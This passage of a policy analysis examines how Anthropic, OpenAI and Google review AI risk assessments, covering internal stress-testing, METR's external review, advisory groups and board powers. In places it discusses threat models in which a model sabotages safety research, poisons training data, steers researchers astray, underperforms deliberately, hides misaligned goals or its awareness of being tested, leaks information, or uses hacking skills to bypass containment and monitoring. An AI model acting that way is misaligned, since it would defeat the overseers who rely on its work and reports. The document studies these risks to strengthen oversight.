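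The internal reviewers had broad access to evidence and a mandate to find flaws, yet the mistake was discovered because an outsider asked. One case cannot show that outsiders are better at this, and Ziegler and Hubinger may have caught other errors that the authors corrected before anyone else saw them. But colleagues could plausibly miss this error because people who work together tend to treat a shared belief about their own training process as background knowledge. METR had to ask for it in writing, and an internal team could ask for the same list.

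METR also wanted to compare the answers with what employees believed, so it asked to interview staff who had not seen those answers. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

### Objections to the threat model itself

METR agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were gone. METR thought none of the remaining issues was serious enough to change the main conclusion.

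These were METR's objections, and the internal team's may well have differed, but they show how a threat model can be criticized in practice. One significant objection was that Anthropic had not explained how it reached the ratings in the table, which listed sabotaging safety research as highly difficult and poisoning training data as moderately difficult. METR pointed out that the difficulty probably depends on the company's own precautions, and that without any, current systems could conceivably be capable of such sabotage.

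If one word in the table changed, so that targeted sabotage of research was rated easy, its frequency and difficulty ratings would match those for leaks, the route the authors were least able to rule out. The claims that Opus 4 was unreliable and bad at concealment would no longer help much, because both were about complex tasks. Anthropic would have to rely more on its monitoring, which it rated as moderate protection, and on the model's lack of dangerous goals. The damage would also be more direct than from a leak.

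METR also thought Anthropic had neglected the possibility that a model could steer safety researchers towards the wrong questions, though it classed this objection as minor. Anthropic had focused on a model doing experiments badly, and estimated that deliberate poor work would be unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a specific experiment or safeguard. Such steering could waste months of a team's work, even if the model ran each experiment quickly.

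The other two significant issues were about evidence. METR thought Opus 4 might hide misaligned goals, or recognise that it was in a test, without writing any reasoning about it, but considered this unlikely because of the model's limited abilities and Anthropic's experience with earlier models. METR also questioned how much reassurance Anthropic could draw from exercises in which auditors had found flaws planted in model organisms. Those flaws were broad and easy to trigger, and METR was more worried about rare or sophisticated ones.

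### A rehearsal with little at stake

The pilot was both an assessment and a rehearsal of the policy process. Anthropic wanted to learn what would be hard about writing such a case, find gaps in its safety strategy, and test a system of internal and external review before it needed one. It had determined that Opus 4 was below the relevant threshold, so compliance with the policy did not depend on the report.

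That made it a good time to experiment, but a poor test of how the reviewers would behave under pressure. The model was already in public use, so Ziegler and Hubinger could disagree with their colleagues without delaying its launch. A review written in the last week before a launch, with customers waiting, would be a much harder test of the same process.

The rehearsal showed how long careful review can take. More than nine weeks passed between the main draft and the final version on 26 October, and the authors had deliberately put completeness ahead of speed. By then, Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The argument did not straightforwardly cover either, because Sonnet 4.5 was more capable than the model under review and both new models were more aware of being in an evaluation.

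The report partly addressed this problem by listing the claims it depended on, with examples of events that would undermine each one unless Anthropic investigated further. One such event would be the company using a new model in a setting relevant to one of the nine routes while fewer than 25 technical staff had any meaningful view of its behaviour. Another would be a training run with at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as the last covered model's. An internal critic can check conditions like these quickly, without reopening the whole argument.

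### After the pilot

Anthropic used the team again for the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report in February 2026. The result mattered more this time because the company could not easily rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. As in the pilot, the internal team and Anthropic's technical staff had access to the text redacted from the public version.

METR (2026) reviewed two versions of that report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and recommended that readers use its review of the earlier one, which covers the report as METR first received it. According to METR's February review, Anthropic shared a draft of the internal Alignment Stress-Testing team's review with METR and answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR also had access to five passages missing from the public version, according to its March review.

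Sharing an internal critique with outside reviewers is useful even when the public cannot read it, because the reviewers can see where the company's own staff have doubts and ask about those points first. But they may then spend less time looking elsewhere. In the pilot, METR received the internal team's draft shortly after its own review began, so the two reviews of the report were not entirely independent.

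Sabotage became the first threat model in Anthropic's full Risk Report of February 2026. Anthropic listed the difficulty of producing "coherently or subtly misaligned research models" among its reasons for what it expected of the model. Experiments like those Hubinger's team runs can evidently support an assessment as well as undermine it. If skilled researchers struggle to build a subtly misaligned model on purpose, that is some evidence that one is unlikely to appear by accident. The evidence is weaker if ordinary training can produce flaws that the researchers don't know how to imitate.

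Outside critics have continued to accept Anthropic's conclusions while disputing its arguments. In April 2026 the company concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk from misalignment. A critic on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed, but "substantially on priors", meaning largely because of prior expectations. The critic thought Anthropic had relied on weak evidence that its tests would have caught a misaligned model, and that the gaps in this evidence might invalidate future assessments.

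METR had been similarly reassured about Opus 4, partly by the model's limited abilities. That reassurance will not last as models improve, and the pilot report predicted that models in the fairly near future might be able to subvert many of its tests. A reviewer who accepts the conclusion but not the argument is in effect warning about the next model, and an executive who reads only the verdict will miss that warning.

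The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees receive the Risk Reports, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report but had not, as thezvi noted with some disapproval. Without an outside review, the trustees depend more on criticism from the company's own employees.

### How independent the reviewers are

Bowman described the Alignment Stress-Testing team as "an independent team at Anthropic". It was independent of the report in that Ziegler and Hubinger were not among its authors. But they work for the company whose model they were assessing, and the team's criticism goes to that company's chief executive. In his talk, Hubinger explained who makes the final decisions but not whom he reports to. His reporting line could matter because a reviewer whose manager commissioned the assessment has more to lose from a harsh verdict than one who reports to somebody outside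 the project.

The pilot had some protection against pressure of this kind. Anthropic published the reviewers' names, so their reputations were at stake along with the authors'. It also showed METR the internal review both before and after redaction, so METR could have noticed if the company had cut an embarrassing objection. METR was under a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, but METR reported that the company made no changes to it.

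None of this protects against assumptions that the authors and reviewers share. In their analysis of leaks, the authors assumed that Anthropic's success reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe on balance, and therefore that a leak that damaged the company would increase the risk. Someone who believed the opposite would be unlikely to take a job there. An internal reviewer can question the assumption, but a critic who thinks Anthropic is speeding up a dangerous race would be much more likely to do so. Experiments on assigned dissent also raise the question of whether people argue as well for a position they were assigned as for one they believe.

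Anthropic often debates its decisions in writing, and the authors mention in a footnote that Claude can come across these documents while working, which makes it more likely to see arguments against a particular decision. They were thinking of a model that might leak information because it disapproved of something the company had done. A written critique of Anthropic's safeguards helps the people deciding whether to release a model, but they may not want the model to read it.

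OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also examines assessments, but its task is to recommend a decision, not to argue against them. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried another way around the problem of a shared employer. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's public models in early summer 2025, using their own in-house evaluations for behaviour such as flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. The testers had no stake in the other company's product, but they examined its models, not its threat models. A route to harm missing from OpenAI's analysis might show up as a surprising result on one of Anthropic's tests, but only if Anthropic's employees had thought of the route themselves.

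## Advisory groups whose recommendations executives can reject

Anthropic's stress-testing team can tell the chief executive that an assessment is wrong. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has a broader role. It recommends what to do about each new model, but the chief executive or a designee can reject its advice.

### What the group receives and recommends

OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to every frontier model it plans to release, and to any agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only employees will use it. The framework also covers major changes to existing models, such as publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes). In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes "the final determination" of whether the framework applies. This gives the SAG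 real power, because a model outside the framework needs no report and gets no recommendation.

OpenAI runs automated tests on each covered model, and staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, noting anything that should affect how the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) interprets them. The SAG can conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards, or that it has not and recommend no further action. If the evidence is too thin, the group can ask for a deep dive. It can request any activity as part of the deep dive, so a member who distrusts the automated tests could ask for a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. When a model scores below the tests' pass marks, the SAG "may conclude" that the capability is absent but does not have to, and it is supposed to consider all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

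If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also receives a Safeguards Report with OpenAI's analysis of the routes to harm and the residual risk, and evidence that the safeguards work. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse safeguards from earlier ones. This saves work, but a route to harm overlooked in one report could easily be overlooked in the next.

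OpenAI's SAG considers disruption and competition before the chief executive sees its recommendations. OpenAI asks the group to keep them "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The group must also consider which dangerous models other companies have released and how well those companies protect them. If the SAG recommends delaying a launch, an executive should therefore assume that it has already looked for a less disruptive option.

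### The group's role in threat models

Nearly all of this work concerns finished reports, but the group also approves the threat models themselves. OpenAI writes that "SAG reviews and approves these threat models", referring to those for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, the three categories it tracks most closely. OpenAI says each of these threat models identifies specific risks and sets the corresponding thresholds. The group's approval therefore seems to cover both the account of how harm could happen and the point at which OpenAI has to act.

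OpenAI's list of the SAG's responsibilities in Appendix B omits its duty to approve threat models. The list includes overseeing the design of the framework, reviewing reports on each deployment, and making recommendations. Approving threat models might count as overseeing the design, but someone who read only the appendix would reasonably think the group's work started with the reports. OpenAI also promises to "maintain" threat models but does not specify how often the SAG must reapprove them. A threat model from 2025 could be badly out of date by the end of 2026.

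The SAG's explicit approval of threat models appears to date from April 2025. In February, OpenAI (2025) told the Paris AI summit that the SAG "evaluates risk levels, thresholds, and mitigation strategies", a list that omits threat models. Under the first version of OpenAI's framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the Preparedness team looked for unfamiliar dangers and argued for adding new categories of risk. The SAG assessed each proposal and passed it to the company's leadership. The group therefore had a say in which harms OpenAI studied, but OpenAI did not mention any approval of the scenarios within each category.

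Security threat models, which describe how someone might steal or misuse a model, go through a separate process. OpenAI requires regular reviews of them and sends its leadership reports on the resulting security controls, but it doesn't mention the SAG in this process. An SAG member worried about theft by an employee could still raise the concern when the group receives a Safeguards Report, which also covers security controls.

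A Safeguards Report can also give the group a reason to reopen a threat model. Suppose the approved threat model for cyberattacks assumes that a human must coordinate each stage of an attack, and OpenAI then wants to release a feature that lets copies of its model coordinate with each other. The release needs a new review if the feature makes the existing reports inapplicable. A member could point out that the report omits attacks without a human coordinator, and the group could decline to find the safeguards sufficient. But the existing tests would probably have measured how much the model helps a human attacker, so the company would need new tests after it had already planned the launch.

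### Who sits on the group and who decides

OpenAI's leadership, which the company defines as the chief executive or a designee, appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. Members serve renewable one-year terms, and the chair's role is supposed to rotate. In 2023 OpenAI promised to consult the board about these appointments, but the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework has no such promise.

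The chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". OpenAI does not describe a vote, so the group could apparently recommend a launch that the chair supports but most members oppose. Short terms make a group less likely to become complacent, but they also mean that members who want to stay need the approval of the executives they advise. Members presumably depend on the same executives for budgets and promotions.

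The leadership then makes the final decision, with or without the SAG's participation. OpenAI explains that the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by prolonging the discussion, but the rule is much broader than that explanation requires. OpenAI could have prevented a filibuster by letting the leadership proceed after a deadline, but the rule lets them proceed without asking the group at all. The rule does allow an executive to stop a dangerous launch without waiting for a committee to meet.

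OpenAI also has a fast track for urgent cases, such as a sudden change in what it knows about a model's safety. The SAG processes the report quickly, and its chair works with the leadership on any immediate response. In an example OpenAI gave in 2023, the Preparedness team discovers a better way of prompting a model and forecasts that the cyber risk will become critical within six months. The team requests the fast track, the SAG accepts the evidence, and the chief executive agrees. OpenAI then stops training the model until it has measures in place to reduce the risk.

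In the 2023 document's other example, a model has become highly persuasive, and again everyone agrees. The SAG accepts the evidence, the leadership adopts the group's plan, and the board does not overrule it. OpenAI gave no example of a chief executive rejecting the group's advice, which is when the rules would matter most.

Some decisions to stop work no longer need an executive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a new system for monitoring training and evaluations. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI is evidently willing to make stopping the default when the evidence is unclear. It could apply the same principle to a disputed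 recommendation from the SAG, although pausing a training run for an afternoon is far easier than cancelling a product launch.

### What the board can see and stop

The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions. Under the April 2025 framework, it gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports from leadership. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

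In some respects, the board was better informed under the 2023 rules. OpenAI promised to send it the appropriate documents "without needing to proactively ask", and the Preparedness team's monthly report went to the board as well as to the SAG and the leadership. Neither promise appears in the April 2025 version. The SSC can still ask for a report, but it has to know there is something to ask about. OpenAI also sets no deadline before a launch for showing the committee the SAG's recommendation.

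The SSC gained a stronger power when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change in return for commitments. The California Attorney General (2025) set out that state's terms in a 27 October memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit.

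Under the agreements, the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit and can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. This goes beyond the April 2025 framework, which gave the power to reverse decisions to the board. If the SSC learns of a serious route to harm that OpenAI's threat model omits, it can stop the release without first proving that the model has crossed a threshold.

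Directors of the for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that has followed the restructuring, considers this the most important of the 20 concessions the attorneys general obtained. A director may not, for example, vote for a risky launch because investors expect the revenue.

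The agreements also separate the two boards, though only partly. The Delaware Department of Justice announced in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the SSC's chair, would have to be off the for-profit board. The chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on it. But the other nonprofit directors may serve on both boards, so some of the people who oversee the company's safety decisions may also help run it.

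The SSC could also face a financial conflict of interest. *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (CalMatters, 2025) reports that the Foundation received about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion. Halting an important release could reduce the value of that stake. CalMatters asked OpenAI how it would protect the Foundation's independence and got no reply. The main protection against this conflict is the rule that directors consider only the mission, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether a director who voted for a launch had followed it.

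### How the rules have changed

OpenAI has published three main accounts of this process. The newest, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, leaves some of these rules to the Preparedness Framework.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the SAG receives | Monthly reports; proposals to change the framework | Reports on covered models; reviews of emerging risks; proposals to change the framework | Not stated |
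| Who approves threat models | Not stated | The SAG, for the three tracked categories | Not stated |
| Who appoints the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership | Not stated |
| Who makes the final decision | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee | Refers to the April 2025 rules |
| What the board or its committees can do | The board receives documents without asking and may reverse decisions | The SSC can require reports; the board may reverse decisions | The SSC and the board of OpenAI Ireland oversee material changes to the framework |
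| What OpenAI records | Reports and decisions, visible to the board and to staff, with redactions | Reports to the SAG, and the group's decision and reasoning | A written justification for accepting the risk |

The written justification is a useful addition because OpenAI promises to include foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. For example, the company might accept a risk because only vetted customers can use a model, and a reviewer could then reopen the decision if access widened. But advice from the SAG and outside experts informs the justification "as available and appropriate". It is unclear whether OpenAI must always have a recommendation from the SAG, or whether an executive who rejects one must respond to it in writing.

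Lawyers have a larger role in the 2026 framework, which makes sense because OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements. The legal department oversees updates, and the SAG is one of seven individuals or groups that may propose changes, along with the general counsel and the chief compliance officer. The SAG therefore has less influence over this document than over the Preparedness Framework, where the group makes a recommendation on every proposed change.

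OpenAI has been working on newer rules since August 2026. It promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and gave no date, although the headline of Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) refers to a rewrite. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which rated the company's Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version.

In that version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. During August, OpenAI tightened its security and monitoring for Astra and described the changes in blog posts. It had not yet written them into the framework that the SAG oversees, though they may well have been sensible precautions.

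OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, describes a framework the company was developing to codify its new practices. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning continues. It intends this documentation to become a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. This would move some reviews much earlier, since the people in charge would have to justify continuing the training. OpenAI had apparently still not published a replacement framework by mid-November.

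OpenAI's latest description of the SAG's role is less definite than its April 2025 rules, which make the SAG responsible for assessing every covered deployment. In November, the company wrote that its decisions at each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. The newer wording may just be loose, especially as it also covers early research, but the next framework will need to specify which reviews are compulsory.

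Accounts also differ on who now prepares the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work by subject. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff are responsible for separate subjects.

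Some threats cross those boundaries. In its cyber threat model, OpenAI warns that an AI model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work alone for long periods might bypass the systems that contain and monitor it. The company could then lose its ability to track every other risk. A specialist in cyberattacks might notice the hacking skills but underestimate how they would affect a biological evaluation. If nobody below Jain looks at the subjects together, the SAG may be one of the few places where anyone does.

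### Google and the other developers

Google DeepMind has two internal councils that deal with safety: the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google listed both among the bodies that might approve its response when a model reached an alert threshold. In the 2026 version's release rule, Google names neither council and leaves the decision to an unspecified "governance function".

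This function formally has more power than the SAG, because Google requires its approval before an external release. But outsiders cannot tell whether it is one of the councils, another committee or a single executive. If it is an executive, Google's arrangement may be close to OpenAI's, with advisers whom Google's description leaves out. Knowing who approves would also help outsiders judge the approval, because a council of safety researchers and a committee of product managers could ask very different questions about the same safety case.

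Anthropic names its decision-makers, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive. For the rest of the industry, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, comparisons of published policies give a rough idea of how common such rules are. Every policy that METR compared has an accountability provision, but a company can have one without giving anyone except its executives the power to stop a release.

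*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The paper notes that lawmakers increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account. Vague wording is therefore a practical problem, because a regulator investigating a bad release needs to know who reviewed the evidence, who accepted the risk, and whether anyone could have stopped the release. OpenAI does at least specify which of its companies is responsible in the United States and which in the European Union, and it makes the board of OpenAI Ireland responsible for overseeing risk under the European rules.

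### The case for and against executive decision

The best argument for letting an executive decide is that everyone knows who is responsible. If a committee approves a dangerous model, each member can claim to have relied on the others, which a chief executive who read a recommendation and rejected it cannot do. The chief executive also controls the money, staff and computing power needed to make the safeguards good enough for release, while a committee could block the launch but not provide those resources. OpenAI expressly makes its leadership responsible for funding the framework.

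Giving the SAG a veto might make its advice worse, as long as executives choose its members. Executives risk little by appointing a persistent critic to a group whose advice they can reject. If the same critic could block the company's most important product, they would have a much stronger reason to appoint somebody else. A binding vote would therefore require a different way of choosing members, perhaps appointment by the SSC.

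Making an executive responsible for a decision constrains them only if other people can find out what they decided and why. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it has not promised to publish what its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommended. Readers might therefore not know that the group had objected.

The main argument against letting executives decide is that they face commercial pressure. The person who accepts the risk is also responsible for revenue, relations with investors and the company's position against its rivals. A delay hurts the business immediately and visibly, whereas the harm it prevents may never have happened. Even a conscientious executive could come to believe that the evidence for launching is stronger than it is.

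OpenAI seemed to give way to this pressure in April 2025. It had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but Fortune (2025) reported that it would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. The 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous capabilities if its protections were good enough. Allowing high-risk models with precautions was therefore a less important change than replacing the fixed limit with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which gives executives more room to argue about what is sufficient.

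In 2023 OpenAI said that the SAG would call for safety drills, recommended at least once a year, which might cover how to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture". In 2025 it made the drills a lower priority and turned to continuous testing of its safeguards. That testing can show whether a safeguard fails under attack, but not whether a chief executive would delay a profitable launch on the SAG's advice.

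Recent evidence on whether OpenAI's leadership prioritizes safety is mixed. California sued the company in November 2026, and the state's attorney general accused it of an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That accusation is unproven, and OpenAI has also accepted serious delays, including pausing some training for two weeks and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Those decisions suggest that executives can put safety first after a serious incident, but they are weak evidence that the advisory process worked, because OpenAI has not said whether the SAG recommended them.

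Pressure may also affect the advice before it reaches an executive. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI had dismissed from its safety staff, wrote to the SSC, the SAG and another advisory body in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They warned that the handling of their dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their own account of a disputed matter. If they are right, giving the SAG a stronger vote would not solve the problem, because the group depends on employees to tell it what is wrong with a report.

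The SSC could reduce some of these problems without taking decisions away from the chief executive. It can already require reports and halt a release. Before a launch, it could ask to see every SAG recommendation, the names of any members who disagreed, and the chief executive's reasons for any rejection.

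## Approval by a named officer and the chief executive

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) both approve the company's assessment of the risks from its models. The RSO helps make decisions about releases, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend them.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) sign off the Risk Report, which comes out every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, the company's specialists assess the risks and write a draft. The company then asks staff for "comprehensive internal feedback", especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. This feedback includes the stress-testing team's reviews. The company usually also consults trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report with the internal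 feedback and any outside feedback that has arrived, and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about developing or deploying the models. After approving the report, they promptly send it, their decision and the internal feedback to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees that elects some of the directors.

Sending the criticism with the report is a sensible rule, because directors can read an objection in the critic's own words. But the directors and trustees normally hear about a decision after the executives have made it. The list of what the Board receives also omits the outside feedback that the executives saw, though the executives may well pass it on.

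In the ordinary process, a full external review also starts after the executives have approved the report. When Anthropic commissions one, it sends the reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the Board and LTBT, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have these reviews finished before the Board and LTBT consider the report.

The two executives can object to a threat model in the report only after the tests, when many of the models are already in public use. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks, but its written approval steps cover only Risk Reports. Each report must also discuss whether certain decisions since the previous report to use models inside the company still look reasonable, so the two executives approve a document that assesses some of their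 own decisions.

### When the argument depends on competitors

The Board and LTBT have more power when the case for proceeding relies heavily on what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own models add relatively little risk given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If this argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

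A made-up example shows why the argument needs extra scrutiny. Suppose a terrorist group has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 10% chance with a model from any one of three companies. The first company to release its model adds nine percentage points. The second and third add nothing, because the group needs only one model. If each company expects the other two to go ahead, all three can honestly report that their own release makes no difference, even though together they make the attack ten times as likely to succeed.

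Anthropic also requires a fuller explanation when it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies its decision "based partly" on such a comparison. It must then describe its competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its assessment, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. Since "partly" is a lower threshold than "a major role", a report could include this explanation and still not need the Board's approval.

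Anthropic does not specify who decides which side of that line a report falls on. The RSO makes judgement calls about what the policy means, so the decision may well fall to the RSO, whose approval would otherwise be enough. The drafters could also give two reasons for proceeding, one about competitors and one about safeguards, and claim that the second would have been enough on its own. A director who doubted this could ask them to remove the comparison with competitors and check whether the conclusion still held.

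### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic lists six duties for the RSO, and says there may be others:

- proposing updates to the policy when needed
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the risk assessments
- checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources
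- receiving and dealing with reports of possible noncompliance
- making judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy

The RSO's listed duties do not include reviewing threat models before anyone builds the tests. The first duty comes closest, because an RSO who thinks a capability threshold describes the wrong danger can propose a different one. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the Board approves them in consultation with the LTBT.

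In July 2026, for example, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research. The company had discussed a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall rate of progress unchanged. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the two effects might continue to offset each other. A director could have objected that if the slowdown came from a temporary chip shortage, progress might accelerate sharply when the shortage ended. That objection would have challenged the threat model itself, and the rules for changing the policy gave the Board a chance to raise it.

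Anthropic has chosen founders for the post. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, took over in 2024 from Sam McCandlish, who remained chief technology officer, according to the website AI Productivity. The company was then also hiring someone to lead its responsible scaling work. Kaplan was still chief science officer in November 2026, and his duties included technical research, model evaluation and reducing risk, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026). He was probably still RSO earlier that year, since thezvi listed the "CSO" and the chief executive among those who could veto big advances in capabilities.

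Neither man is financially independent of the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the founders' shareholdings on 30 September 2026, as given in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market flotation. Kaplan had about 242.4 million shares, McCandlish 243.4 million and Amodei 245.3 million. A delay that hurt the share price would cost the RSO almost as much as the chief executive.

### If the two disagree

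Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the RSO "will make the ultimate determination". The policy has no rule for cases where one wants to approve a report and the other refuses. The wording most naturally means that both must agree, which would give each of them a veto. However, the policy does not specify who appoints the RSO, who can remove them, or whether they report to the chief executive. If the chief executive can replace the RSO, he may be able to get around a veto by appointing someone who will approve the report.

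A disagreement might not reach the Board either. The executives must send the Board their decision and the internal feedback "following approval", so the requirement doesn't apply if they can't agree to approve the report. The trustees might hear about the dispute in one of their regular briefings, and outsiders would eventually notice that a Risk Report was overdue. But a report can take up to six months, while a disagreement about a launch might have to be settled in days.

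The RSO could try to settle the question by ruling that the policy requires both approvals, but it would be awkward for one side of a dispute to decide what the rules mean. A clearer rule would be that nothing proceeds without both approvals and that the Board is told immediately of any refusal.

### How the rules changed

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since 2023. The table gives the changes that matter most for approval and for pausing.

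| Version | Approval and review | Pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Requires the company to appoint an RSO | Promises a pause if adequate safeguards are not ready for the next capability level |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Expands the RSO's duties; adds internal critique and outside expert input | Keeps the promise |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Introduces Risk Reports | Replaces the general promise with narrower ones that depend on competitors |
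| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies how the company uses internal feedback | Makes explicit that Anthropic may pause in other cases too |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Gives the LTBT new powers over external review and a right to regular briefings | No change announced |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Revises the threshold for automated research; requires disclosure of every redaction | No change announced |

Version 2 also moved Anthropic away from approving tests in advance. Instead of using evaluations specified beforehand, the company now had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that its best tests changed too often for the Board to approve them first. This is reasonable, since directors are unlikely to be good judges of a virology test and a fixed list would soon be out of date. But Anthropic did not replace the Board's approval by requiring a specialist to approve the threat model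 before testing. The same version added an internal critique, which became the stress-testing team's job, but it took place after the tests.

The LTBT gained its new powers on 29 April 2026. It can now request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. The company must also brief the trustees regularly on model training, capability evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses. These briefings may be the trustees' best chance to question a threat model early, because they cover plans as well as results. A trustee could ask which actors an evaluation is meant to cover before anyone runs it.

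The executives cannot refuse a request for an external review, but the trustees have to make one.

### Approving a report and promising to pause

Before 2026, according to GovAI, Anthropic was committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The chief executive and the RSO had some discretion over what counted as adequate, but if they concluded that the safeguards fell short, the policy required a pause.

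Under version 3, the executives can reach the same conclusion about the safeguards and still proceed. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers do not. A Risk Report has to discuss, where relevant, whether the company meets those recommendations and whether the benefits justify the risks. The executives may therefore approve a report that describes a shortfall. Anthropic says it made the change because, if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

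Anthropic retained two promises to delay, both limited to models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions. Neither promise covers a close race against a company whose safeguards are weak or unknown, when commercial pressure would probably be greatest. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

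Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, criticised version 3 for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism of the company with a list of costly decisions, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering strictly for biological risks and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These decisions are good evidence that Amodei will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but weaker evidence of what he would do in a closer race or what a different chief executive would do. A binding commitment is mainly useful in those cases.

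The old commitment was also less binding than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay published on the day of the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the company had to change the policy publicly to drop a written commitment, as it did in February 2026. Under the current version, the executives can decline to pause without changing the policy.

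They can also pause when the policy does not require it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) groups the company's recent steps as voluntary actions. The announcement is hard to reconcile with the view that loosening the commitment meant Anthropic would never stop. But because the pause is voluntary, the people in charge can end it whenever they choose.

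### Can a senior insider restrain the chief executive?

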